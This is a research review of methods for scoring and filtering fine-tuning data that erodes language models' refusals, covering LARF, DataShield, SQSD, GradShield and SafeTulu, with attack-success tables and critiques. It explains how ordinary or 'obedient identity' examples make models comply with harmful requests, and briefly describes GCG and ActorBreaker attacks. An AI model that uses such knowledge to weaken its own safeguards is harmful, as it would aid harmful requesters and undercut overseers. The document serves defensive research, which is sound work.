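Near-duplicates may explain part of the remaining difference. The examples chosen from Alpaca by representation include a request for five ways to motivate yourself and one for five strategies to increase motivation. A hundred such examples push the parameters in nearly the same direction, while the effects of a hundred random lists on different subjects partly cancel out. A ratio that treats each example as independent would not account for this, just as it did not account for the docetaxel reports that probably came from one court case.

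### A later score and newer models

Li and colleagues' method, LARF, returned to using representations but kept the comparison with refusals. They first looked for the layer that most affects refusals, using 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, such as ones about killing time, which an overcautious model may refuse. They strengthened or weakened one layer at a time by 10% or 20% and measured how the number of refusals changed. The 13th layer had the largest effect in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and the 18th in Qwen2.5.

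They then took each training example's representation from that layer and calculated

score = similarity to harmful answers − similarity to refusals

using 100 harmful requests from 20 categories as anchors. To test the score, they fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples. The table shows the ASR on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, after training on examples from Alpaca.

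| Model | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 random | 1,000 chosen by the 2024 gradient score | 1,000 chosen by LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.25% | 25.00% | 49.00% | 52.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.25% | 22.50% | 11.00% | 49.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.25% | 27.50% | 44.50% | 44.50% |

The gradient score nearly matched LARF on two of the models, but on Llama 3.1 it did worse than random selection, and the model ended up slightly safer than before. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison while testing their own score. On Llama 3.1 with Alpaca, they measured 26.25% for random examples, 28.50% for the gradient score and 38.25% for LARF. The gradient score beat random selection this time, but by too little to be useful. A developer therefore can't assume that a score tested on one model will work on its successor, even one as closely related as Llama 3.1 is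 to Llama 3.

Li and colleagues also counted point-by-point answers among the top-ranked examples, and they published the average for each collection. That makes it possible to calculate the PRRs that the 2024 figures could not provide:

| Collection and model | Point-by-point answers in the top 1,000 | Among the remaining examples | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, Llama 3 | 51.6% | 27.1% | 1.9 |
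| Alpaca, Llama 3.1 | 87.2% | 26.4% | 3.3 |
| Alpaca, Qwen2.5 | 55.8% | 27.0% | 2.1 |
| Dolly, Llama 3 | 22.2% | 7.0% | 3.2 |
| Dolly, Llama 3.1 | 20.1% | 7.1% | 2.8 |
| Dolly, Qwen2.5 | 17.7% | 7.3% | 2.4 |

For Llama 3, lists make up more than half of the top examples from Alpaca but less than a quarter of those from Dolly. Lists are much rarer in Dolly overall, however, so the ratios suggest that they matter more there. The Alpaca ratio would fall below the original PRR threshold of 2.

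Answer length may confound these ratios. The top-ranked Alpaca answers averaged between 333 and 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole collection. Long answers are more likely to contain lists, so LARF may pick up lists because it favours long answers. The expected number of lists could be calculated separately for short, medium and long answers, much as Norén adjusted for age in the vaccine reports, but Li and colleagues do not give the counts needed.

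Lists are also not a reliable marker in every kind of data. In Magicoder, a collection of programming examples, 288 of Qwen2.5's top 1,000 answers used lists, compared with 259 expected from the collection's average.

### Removing the flagged examples

In practice, a developer wants to remove the most harmful examples and train on the rest. Li and colleagues tested this on samples of 10,000 examples from Magicoder, the medical collection PubMedQA and the maths collection MetaMath. They removed the 2,000 highest-ranked examples from each sample and compared the result with removing 2,000 at random. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4, with GPT-4o as the judge.

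| Model and data | Random removal | Removal by LARF | Removal by the 2024 gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Magicoder | 28.00% | 22.00% | 25.25% |
| Llama 3, PubMedQA | 29.25% | 28.75% | 32.75% |
| Llama 3, MetaMath | 18.75% | 18.00% | 18.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Magicoder | 14.50% | 10.25% | 10.75% |
| Llama 3.1, PubMedQA | 11.00% | 10.25% | 20.50% |
| Llama 3.1, MetaMath | 14.50% | 14.50% | 16.50% |

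Removing examples with LARF lowered the ASR by at most six points and made no difference for Llama 3.1 trained on MetaMath. Training on LARF's top Alpaca examples alone had raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 by 27 points compared with random examples. Removing examples by the gradient score sometimes raised the ASR, nearly doubling it for Llama 3.1 trained on PubMedQA.

The two experiments are not directly comparable because they used different data and different judges. Fine-tuning also changed a much smaller part of the model in the removal test, which may have limited the damage that filtering could prevent. But the earlier liver-failure example suggests a more general reason to expect a gap. Drug X had a PRR of 5 but accounted for only 10 of the 1,008 reports of liver failure, so taking it off the market could have prevented at most about 1% of those cases. Similarly, a few fine-tuning examples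 can be unusually harmful even though the thousands of ordinary examples left after filtering cause most of the total damage.

Zhang and colleagues ran a removal test on Alpaca and Dolly themselves, again with 10,000 examples and the top 20% removed. For Llama 3.1, which had an ASR of 11.00% on DirectHarm4 before fine-tuning, they found:

| Data | No filtering | Removal by the 2024 gradient score | Removal by LARF |
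|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 61.75% | 52.00% | 39.50% |
| Dolly | 80.50% | 71.50% | 50.25% |

Here LARF prevented about 44% of the increase on both collections, far more than in the other test. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with removing examples at random, so some of the benefit may have come from training on 2,000 fewer examples. The model also remained much less safe than before fine-tuning.

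Their figures support the idea that ordinary examples cause much of the damage. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on 10,000 unfiltered Alpaca examples gave an ASR of 61.75%, while the 1,000 examples that LARF ranked most harmful gave 38.25% with the same number of passes. In 2024, researchers had found that 100 selected examples did more harm than all of Alpaca, but they had trained on those 100 for five passes in small batches and on all of Alpaca for only one pass.

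The gradient score has done little better on Tulu 3, a much larger collection with 939,343 examples. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the score to remove 20% of the collection, and the ASR under one standard attack changed by less than three points on each of the four models they tested.

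## Scoring examples by how they would move an aligned model

LARF ranks a training example by its resemblance to known harmful answers and refusals. The ranking does not depend on how the aligned model would have answered the same prompt, so an example can rank highly even if the model already gives that kind of answer and would learn little from it. Three methods published in 2026 try to measure the change that training on an example would cause. DataShield, by Zhang and colleagues, measures the change in the model's internal representations, SQSD measures it in the model's parameters, and GradShield measures it in the first word of the model's reply to a harmful request.

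### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

A fine-tuned model might answer harmful requests because it no longer recognises them as harmful, or because it has become more willing to answer any request. To tell these explanations apart, Zhang and colleagues computed two directions in the representations of Llama 3 8B. The harmfulness direction is the average difference between 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests, taken at the last token of each request. The compliance direction is the average difference between harmful answers and refusals to the same harmful requests. In the middle layers the two directions were almost perpendicular, so a model could move along one without moving along the other.

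They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and gave it the harmful requests from DirectHarm4. From the middle layers onwards, its representations moved substantially along the compliance direction but hardly at all along the harmfulness direction. In plots of the representations, harmful and harmless requests were also clearly separated both before and after fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training or puts helpfulness in conflict with harmlessness. These results favour the second explanation because they show that the model retains the information needed to recognise a harmful request, though they do not show that it still uses that information.

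### The compliance shift

DataShield scores examples by their movement along the compliance direction. For a given layer, this direction is

v = mean h(x, harmful answer) − mean h(x, refusal)

where h is the model's representation averaged over the tokens of the answer, and x is one of 100 harmful requests. Each request comes with both a harmful answer and a refusal.

To choose the layer, Zhang and colleagues calculate B / (B + W) for each one, where B is the variation between harmful answers and refusals along v, and W is the variation within each group. A value near 1 means the layer separates the groups cleanly. The best layers were 14 for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and 19 for Qwen2.5. Each is one higher than the layer used in LARF, which was chosen by a quite different test. The difference may only reflect whether layers are counted from 0 or 1.

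The score for a training example is its compliance shift:

shift = [h(dataset's answer) − h(model's own answer)] · v

Here v has length 1, and the shift compares the dataset's answer with the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose the dataset's answers to two prompts both have a projection of 0.8 on the compliance direction. If the model's own answer to the first prompt also has a projection of 0.8, the shift is zero. If its answer to the second has a projection of 0.3, the shift is 0.5. A score that ignored the model's own answers would rank the two examples equally.

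In one of the top-ranked Dolly examples, the prompt is a request for views on parenting, and the target answer is a personal essay about its joys and frustrations. An aligned model might have started by saying that it has no children, which would explain why training on this example would shift the model so much.

The model's own answer serves as an expected count, although Zhang and colleagues do not describe it this way. It represents what one would see for that prompt if the dataset contained nothing new to the model. Their definition compares two projections rather than counts, but it is the nearest existing counterpart to an expected count taken from a model.

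In practice, DataShield uses the representation of the prompt's last token in place of the model's own answer, because generating an answer for every prompt would take too long. The reference is then the model's state just before it starts to reply. To support this shortcut, the researchers compared the average shift for answers from seven datasets with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant those answers were. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models.

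That check is weaker than it looks because averages over whole datasets can agree closely even when scores for single examples do not. Many of the answers were also stock phrases of acceptance or refusal, which are easy to tell apart. The comparison also does not show whether the shortcut ranks examples in the same order as the full definition.

### The top and bottom 1,000

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 examples with the largest shifts and, separately, on the 1,000 with the smallest. The table gives the ASR on DirectHarm4. Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the responses.

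| Model and data | Before | 1,000 random | LARF, top 1,000 | DataShield, top 1,000 | DataShield, bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 36.75% | 50.50% | 63.75% | 1.50% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 37.00% | 81.50% | 91.00% | 2.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 26.25% | 38.25% | 47.00% | 0.75% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 21.50% | 82.75% | 84.75% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 26.25% | 45.25% | 45.50% | 0.00% |
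| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 26.75% | 76.00% | 83.50% | 10.20% |

DataShield's lead over LARF ranges from 13 points to almost nothing. In five of the six cases, training on the bottom 1,000 examples made the model safer.

In Dolly, the bottom examples mostly ask the model to classify something or find a fact in a passage, and their answers are short. The top examples include more brainstorming and open questions, with much longer answers. A model trained on very short answers may reply to harmful requests in too few words to do any harm. If so, some of the apparent gain in safety comes from shorter answers rather than more refusals.

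Llama Guard 3, a plain content filter, did better than expected at finding damaging examples. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 Dolly examples that the filter rated most likely to be unsafe gave an ASR of 82.50%, slightly above LARF's result. Some of Dolly's most damaging examples may therefore not look entirely harmless. For instance, one that DataShield ranked highly explains how to fake a fever with a thermometer and a lightbulb to get out of school. But Llama Guard could not identify the safe examples. The 1,000 it ranked safest gave an ASR of 66.75%, far worse than random ones.

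In the removal test described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues got these results with DataShield:

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filtering | Filtered by DataShield | Share of the increase prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% | 58% |
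| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 67% |

The table omits Qwen2.5 on Dolly because its published results without filtering are identical on all three benchmarks to another method's results on Llama 3. This looks like a copying error. The 86% figure is also doubtful. Llama 3 had an ASR of 36.75% after training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples but only 23.75% after training on 10,000, so ten-point differences between runs may not be meaningful.

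Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026), who use the name *DataShield* for a different method, include the comparison with random removal that this test lacked. They fine-tuned four models on Alpaca and measured the ASR on another set of harmful requests. Random removal lowered the ASR by only two to three points, while LARF lowered it by 11 to 36, so most of the benefit in their experiments came from choosing which examples to remove.

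They argue that a score based on one model and one direction transfers poorly, so their own method averages scores from three source models, each with several safe and unsafe directions. On Phi-3, which was not a source model, it reduced the attack success rate from 62.0% to 17.2%, while LARF reduced it to 26.3%.

### Drift towards a harmful model

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, track model parameters. They fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe examples and subtracted its original parameters from the new ones to obtain a danger direction. They did this with two collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. They obtained the safety direction by training the original model to prefer safe answers, using a collection of human comparisons.

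They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary Dolly examples. The parameters drifted steadily along both danger directions and hardly moved along the safety direction. Meanwhile the model's safety score, which a separate model assigned to its responses, fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0.

The score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0 over the first six units of drift, then collapsed even as the drift slowed. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that damage grows faster than the movement that causes it. Drift along the danger directions also appeared in Llama 3.1 and Llama 2, and in fine-tuning on Alpaca, but Llama 3.1 lost safety more steadily on Alpaca.

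Drug-safety analysts would recognise a weakness in this comparison. Wang and colleagues obtained the danger directions by training the model to reproduce target answers, which is also how they trained it on Dolly, but they obtained the safety direction with a procedure based on preferences. Any training on target answers might therefore cause some of the drift towards danger. The comparison would have been fairer if they had obtained the safety direction by training the model to reproduce refusals.

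Their score for a single example, Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation (SQSD), applies the same idea to one training step:

SQSD(z) = Σₘ [⟨uₘ(z), dₘ⟩ − ⟨uₘ(z), sₘ⟩]

Here uₘ(z) is the change that one step on example z makes to the model's m-th weight matrix, and dₘ and sₘ are the danger and safety directions for that matrix. All three have length 1. The score is high when the step points more towards danger than towards safety.

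Wang and colleagues also show that, for a small change, the product of a step with a direction approximates how much more probable the example's answer is to the model at the end of that direction. Without the scaling, and if both parts started from the same model, the score would be proportional to

log p(answer | harmful model) − log p(answer | safe model)

Like the IC, this is the logarithm of a ratio, with the safe model's probability in place of the expected count. Because of the scaling, SQSD itself is only loosely related to this ratio.

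SQSD starts from altered versions of the aligned model. For the danger part, the researchers compute the step from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca. For Qwen3-8B, they used the checkpoint at training step 5,850 of about 6,250, when most of the damage had probably occurred. The safety part starts from the aligned model after a small move along the safety direction. They chose these starting points because safety there was especially sensitive to further movement. From a less sensitive starting point, the top-ranked fifth of Dolly gave an ASR of 38.36% instead of 71.27%.

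### Ranking the whole collection

The tests in the previous section mostly covered the extremes of each ranking. Wang and colleagues divided 5,000 examples into five bands of 1,000, from highest to lowest risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each band for ten passes. The table gives the ASR for Qwen3-8B and Dolly, using BeaverTails for the danger direction.

| Ranking | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
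|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.27% | 29.45% | 10.18% | 7.27% | 2.55% |
| SQSD without scaling the steps | 13.09% | 31.64% | 41.27% | 16.91% | 0.55% |
| LARF | 84.18% | 70.91% | 12.73% | 18.91% | 1.09% |
| The 2024 gradient score | 3.45% | 28.91% | 38.73% | 22.36% | 15.64% |

With SQSD, the ASR fell from each band to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. A random ranking would produce this order once in 120 attempts. On the same test, LARF produced it in none of six combinations.

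A developer who only wants to remove the worst two-fifths of Dolly before training Qwen3-8B doesn't need a perfect order. LARF looks better for this, because training on its two highest-risk bands did far more damage. But its performance varied widely between models. On Llama 2 with Dolly, LARF's highest-risk band gave an ASR of only 1.27%, while SQSD's gave 45.27%.

The figure of ten out of 12 also somewhat overstates how well the scores predict damage. Wang and colleagues normally started from the most sensitive checkpoint, but chose a less sensitive one when the scores from the first did not predict the damage consistently. They switched in three of the 12 combinations, and all three then gave the right order. Of the other nine, where the results did not influence the choice of checkpoint, seven gave the right order. An analyst who tries several comparison drugs and reports the one that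 works has the same problem.

The order also depends on the harmful requests used in the test. For Qwen3-8B and Alpaca, the third band gave an ASR of 18.73% on the main test but 75.96% on another, where it did more damage than the first band. The published figures include no measure of how much results vary between training runs.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, ranking examples with a ready-made reward model that judges how safe an answer is from the text alone. The gap in ASR between the highest and lowest bands averaged 43.8 points, close to the 49.9 for SQSD. Like the Llama Guard result, this suggests that text is a better guide to the most damaging Alpaca and Dolly examples than earlier studies implied. The reward model was much worse at ordering the middle bands.

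Wang and colleagues also used scores from one model to divide the data for another:

| Scores from | Fine-tuned model | Data | Highest-risk band | Lowest-risk band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Alpaca | 42.55% | 1.64% |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Dolly | 79.64% | 28.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Dolly | 55.09% | 7.09% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Dolly | 28.91% | 2.00% |

The ASR never rose from one band to the next in these tests. A developer could therefore score examples on a small model before training a larger one. Scores from a different model family worked less well for finding safe examples. For Llama 3.1, the lowest-risk Dolly band gave an ASR of 4.73% with the model's own scores and 28.00% with scores from Qwen3-8B.

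### Why raw gradients favour short answers

SQSD ranked examples poorly when the training steps were not scaled, because short answers rose to the top. Answers in the highest-risk band averaged only 12 tokens.

Short answers tend to get higher raw scores because training averages the loss over an answer's tokens. The first token is hard to predict because the answer could begin in many ways. In a short answer, the end marker is also hard to predict because the model assigns a higher probability to more text. Suppose these two tokens each have a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1. A five-token answer then has an average loss of 3.0, while a 50-token answer has an average of 1.2. A larger loss tends to produce a larger gradient, and therefore a higher raw score, regardless of how the answer affects refusals.

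To test whether short answers are as harmful as these scores suggest, Wang and colleagues ranked Dolly's examples by answer length alone. Fine-tuning on the shortest fifth, which averaged three tokens, gave an ASR of only 1.82%. Answer length is therefore a confounder, because short answers score highly but do little damage. This hides the link between score and damage, much as including women hid the link between finasteride and breast cancer in men.

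The bias also affects methods unrelated to safety. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The preferred answer was the shorter one in 40.3% of all pairs, but in 80.6% of the 10% of pairs that a simple gradient method selected, an observed-to-expected ratio of 2.0. The paper does not establish whether this skew made the trained models worse.

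The usual remedy is to compare only the directions of gradients and ignore their size. *LESS* (2024), a method for selecting useful training data, did this, as did He and colleagues. SQSD scales the step for each weight matrix separately. In the five-band test, the 2024 gradient score still peaked in the middle band, as SQSD did without scaling, so scaling the gradient as a whole may not be enough.

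Another remedy is to compare each example only with others of similar length, but this could also remove part of a real effect, for example if open questions weaken refusals and tend to have long answers.

### The first word of a refusal

*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the repeated fine-tuning that could fill in the missing event column. It defines an example's harmfulness as the model's expected safety after training without the example, minus its expected safety after training with it. The GradShield score estimates this difference without the extra training runs.

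The estimate needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters, which a count of refusals does not. Hu and colleagues use the model's preference between two first words in its reply to a harmful request:

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is the raw score from which a model calculates the probability of a word. "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot help", while "Sure" usually begins an answer. Before fine-tuning, "I" was the most likely first word for all the harmful requests on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and for about 85% of them on Qwen2.5. "Sure" replaced "I" as the most likely first word within about 25 steps of training on harmful examples.

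If g(z) is the gradient for training example z, and ∇S is the direction in which S rises fastest, one training step on z lowers S by about

η ⟨g(z), ∇S⟩

GradShield uses this product, without the constant η, as the example's score. The score estimates how far each example pushes the model from refusing towards complying, so it can stand in for the missing event. Scoring a whole dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning.

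In the theorem behind the method, the estimate's error relative to the main term grows with the number of training steps times the learning rate. That product is about 0.04 in the main experiments. With 50,000 examples and the same settings it would be nearly 2, so the theorem would no longer guarantee a good estimate. GradShield also computes the score only once, from the aligned model, although the theorem averages over all of training.

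A developer using GradShield first fine-tunes a model on all the data, tests it, and filters the data only if the model fails. If the scores form a single bell curve, the filtering threshold is the mean plus two standard deviations. If two overlapping curves fit much better, the method separates the two groups. The developer then trains again from the original model, and adjusts the threshold if the new model is still unsafe or has become less useful.

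If scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of two standard deviations flags about 2.3% of examples even when none are harmful. In a collection of 50,000, that would be about 1,140 examples. Drug regulators face the same multiple-testing problem. Testing the dataset for damage before filtering it avoids removing examples needlessly when there is none, but not when the damage is spread over many ordinary examples and no separate harmful group exists.

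In the main tests, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. They counted any response without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

| Harmful examples in the mixture | No filtering | Filtered by Llama Guard | Filtered by GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with harmful answers | 98% | 7% | 1% |
| Conversations from tests that provoke harmful replies | 16% | 11% | 6% |
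| Examples that give the model an obedient new identity | 75% | 53% | 1% |

The identity examples are the most relevant because they follow Qi and colleagues' design and contain no openly harmful content. Llama Guard missed much of the danger in them, while GradShield removed nearly all of it. GradShield also worked when the researchers made every harmful answer start with "I can help with this", so its score does not depend on those answers starting with "Sure".

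Even so, separating 100 unusual examples from 1,000 summaries is much easier than finding the few recipes or lists in Alpaca that do more damage than the rest. The tests therefore do not show that GradShield can rank examples within an ordinary collection.

### Anchors and the choice of starting model

The three methods need very different amounts of prior knowledge about harmful behaviour:

| Method | Anchors | Other requirements |
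|---|---|---|
| DataShield | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal | Access to the model's representations |
| SQSD | 3,000 unsafe examples and a collection of safe and unsafe answers to compare | Two training runs to find the directions and another to choose a starting point |
| GradShield | One harmful request and the words "I" and "Sure" | A safety test after fine-tuning |

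All three methods search without labels, although SQSD uses thousands of anchors. Outlier scores that use no anchors can also pick out harmful subsets, but less consistently.

Hu and colleagues justify using a single request by reporting a correlation of 0.92 between scores from one request and average scores from nine others. They calculated it on a mixture of two harmless and three harmful datasets. The large difference between the harmless and harmful data could produce a high correlation even if the harmless examples that scored worst varied from request to request.

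GradShield depends heavily on the model that supplies the scores. Hu and colleagues replaced the aligned model with checkpoints from two training runs, used each checkpoint to filter the same mixed dataset, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on what remained. Checkpoints trained only on harmless data still filtered well, and the models fine-tuned on the filtered data stayed safe. Checkpoints trained partly on harmful data soon stopped separating harmful examples from harmless ones, and the resulting models became highly harmful.

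SQSD, by contrast, works better from a checkpoint that has already lost some of its safety. This may be because SQSD takes its danger and safety directions from separate training runs, while GradShield derives its only safety direction from the model that does the scoring. If that model no longer prefers to refuse, GradShield has no sound baseline for measuring a loss of refusals.

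## Filtering the Tulu 3 training set by gradients

Many of the tests above used samples of 10,000 examples or fewer. Tulu 3, a public collection for training general-purpose chatbots, has nearly a million, including maths problems, programming tasks, real conversations with chatbots, and harmful requests paired with refusals. Reddy and colleagues scored every example by its gradient, removed the highest-scoring 20% and released the rest as SafeTulu. Their appendix lists which kinds of examples the filter removed most often, so readers can examine them as a regulator would examine flagged reports.

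### Compressing each gradient

A full gradient has one number for every model parameter. Even for Qwen 3 0.6B, the small model that Reddy and colleagues used for scoring, the gradients of all 939,343 examples would total more than 500 trillion numbers. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, avoids storing the full gradients. It simplifies the method Li, Le and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LoRIF*.

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. At each token, the gradient for such a matrix depends on the layer's input and on how the loss would change with the layer's output. SimpleLoRIF multiplies both by fixed random matrices, which shortens each to 32 numbers, and then combines them over all the tokens in the example:

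M = (δY P_out)ᵀ (X P_in)

X holds the layer's inputs, δY holds the gradients of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, and P_in and P_out are the random matrices. The result, M, is a 32-by-32 table of 1,024 numbers. The random matrices distort individual gradients but preserve, on average, the dot products between gradients, and the score uses only these dot products.

The method then approximates M by the product of two lists of 32 numbers, u and v, so it stores only 64 numbers per layer. When Li, Le and colleagues tested the same approximation on GPT-2 and OLMo 3 7B, it kept only 30% to 39% of the gradients' squared size.

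The similarity between a training example and an unsafe answer is

similarity = Σ (u · u′)(v · v′)

where u and v come from the training example, u′ and v′ come from the unsafe answer, and the sum runs over the layers. This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients.

Reddy and colleagues took 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts with answers that people had judged safe or unsafe. They clustered these answers by gradient, then scored each training example by how similar its gradient was to the average gradient of the nearest cluster, after adjusting for the gradients' lengths. An example can therefore score highly by resembling one kind of unsafe answer, even if it is unlike the others.

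### Two missing baselines

The original LoRIF compares two gradients, g and g′, with the score g′ᵀ H⁻¹ g, where H is calculated from the gradients of the whole training set. Multiplying by H⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which many training examples push the model. This resembles the use of an expected count in drug-safety signal detection, which also gives less weight to what is common across the collection.

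SimpleLoRIF omits this correction. Reddy and colleagues argue that they only need to rank examples, not estimate the exact effect of each. But the correction can also change the ranking. Li, Le and colleagues retrained GPT-2 on random halves of its data and checked how well each score predicted the results. The correlation was 0.31 for a method with the correction and 0.06 for plain dot products. The gap was smaller in a test on OLMo 3 7B that used only the highest-ranked examples, which is closer to what a filter does.

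The SimpleLoRIF score also leaves out the refusals that He and colleagues needed for a reliable ranking. Refusals may matter less for this score because it differs from their method in several other ways, such as using the whole answer instead of the first ten tokens. Reddy and colleagues did not test it with refusals added.

### Why only four blocks

A language model is a stack of transformer blocks, each containing several linear layers. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass through the whole stack and then a backward pass from the last block towards the first. The backward pass normally takes about twice as long as the forward pass, but SimpleLoRIF stops it after the last four blocks.

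To choose this number of blocks, Reddy and colleagues trained a model on maths problems and scored each test problem by its similarity to the nearest training problem. They then measured how well the scores identified the problems that the model could solve only after training. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a newly solved problem scores higher than one of the others, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and six or eight blocks brought little further improvement.

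They also tried changing the size of the compressed gradients, which made little difference, and using a smaller scoring model, which reduced accuracy too much. Reading only the start of each example worked, but they rejected it because it might fail on longer documents.

An AUC of 0.684 is modest, and the experiment did not directly test refusals. LARF and DataShield use layers chosen for their link to refusals, while SimpleLoRIF uses the last blocks because they require the least compute. A similar experiment with harmful requests could show whether using the last blocks loses information about safety.

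### The cost of filtering

Scoring all of Tulu 3 took 61 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, or about eight GPU-hours. That would cost roughly $20 at the $2.50 per GPU-hour given in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* by Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire needed 128 GPU-hours to apply a different gradient method to 378,000 pairs of answers.

Much of the saving probably comes from the small scoring model. Li, Le and colleagues used a model nearly 12 times as large and processed 2.2 million examples in about 68 hours on one GPU, or around 32,000 examples per GPU-hour. SimpleLoRIF processed about 115,000 per GPU-hour.

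After scoring, a developer still has to train on the filtered data and test the result, preferably several times. Rosser and Lee found in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that retraining took more time and money than any of the scoring methods they tried.

### Attacks on the trained models

Reddy and colleagues fine-tuned three small models and one larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, on SafeTulu and four alternatives. The alternatives were the full Tulu 3 set and three versions with 20% of its examples removed. One version removed examples at random, another used the 2024 gradient score, and the third used a language model that rated the safety of each example's text (an LLM judge). They trained each model three times on each dataset.

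The models were tested with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. A separate classifier judged whether each answer was unsafe.

| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | LLM judge | 2024 gradient score | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
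| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is relative and refers to Qwen, whose ASR fell by 10.7 percentage points. ASR fell by 7.7 points for the small Llama model and 7.0 for Olmo. For Llama 3.1 8B it fell by only 4.7 points, although that is 40% of a much lower starting figure. Removing examples at random lowered that model's ASR by 2.0 points.

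SafeTulu had the lowest ASR on every model, which is good evidence that the filter does better than chance. Its lead over the best alternative is less certain on some models. On Olmo, its ASR was five points lower than the LLM judge's, but both averages had standard errors of more than two points. On Llama 3.1 8B, its ASR was 1.7 points lower than the best alternative's.

The second test, ActorBreaker, spreads a harmful request over a conversation that starts with innocent questions. SafeTulu again had the lowest ASR on every model, but the improvements were smaller:

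| Model | All of Tulu 3 | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 47.0% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 37.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B resisted GCG far better than the small models, but it was about as vulnerable as they were to ActorBreaker. After filtering, more than a third of ActorBreaker attacks still succeeded against each model.

Both tests measure how well refusals withstand an attack. The paper does not report how often the models answered plain harmful requests, which most of the earlier studies measured. It also gives no ASR from before fine-tuning, so readers can't tell whether training on Tulu 3 made these models less safe or, if it did, how much of the damage the filter prevented.

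Filtering mostly had small effects on other abilities. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.5% on the school maths problems in GSM8K after training on SafeTulu, compared with 68.5% after training on the full dataset. Olmo's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 14.4% to 13.6%. Qwen's score for following precise instructions rose from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing examples at random raised it to 45.2%. The three Qwen runs on the full dataset also varied widely, so the gain probably has little to do with which examples the filter removed.

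A model can also appear safer because it refuses more requests of every kind. To check for this, the researchers tested the models on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Three models refused slightly fewer of them, and Olmo's refusal rate rose from 49.5% to 51.1%, so indiscriminate refusal does not explain the results.

SafeTulu covers only one stage of training. Developers often follow that stage with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that preference training on Tulu 3's data made models substantially more likely to answer harmful requests. A developer who filtered only the first stage's data could therefore lose some of the benefit during preference training.

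### How much to remove

Reddy and colleagues also varied the share of examples they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B:

| Share removed | ASR, LLM judge | ASR, SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

With 5% or 10% of the training data removed, SimpleLoRIF was only 1.3 points ahead of the judge, which is within the variation between runs. It had a clear advantage at 20%. At 40% the benefit of SimpleLoRIF had disappeared, so a developer who removed that much would lose useful data without improving safety.

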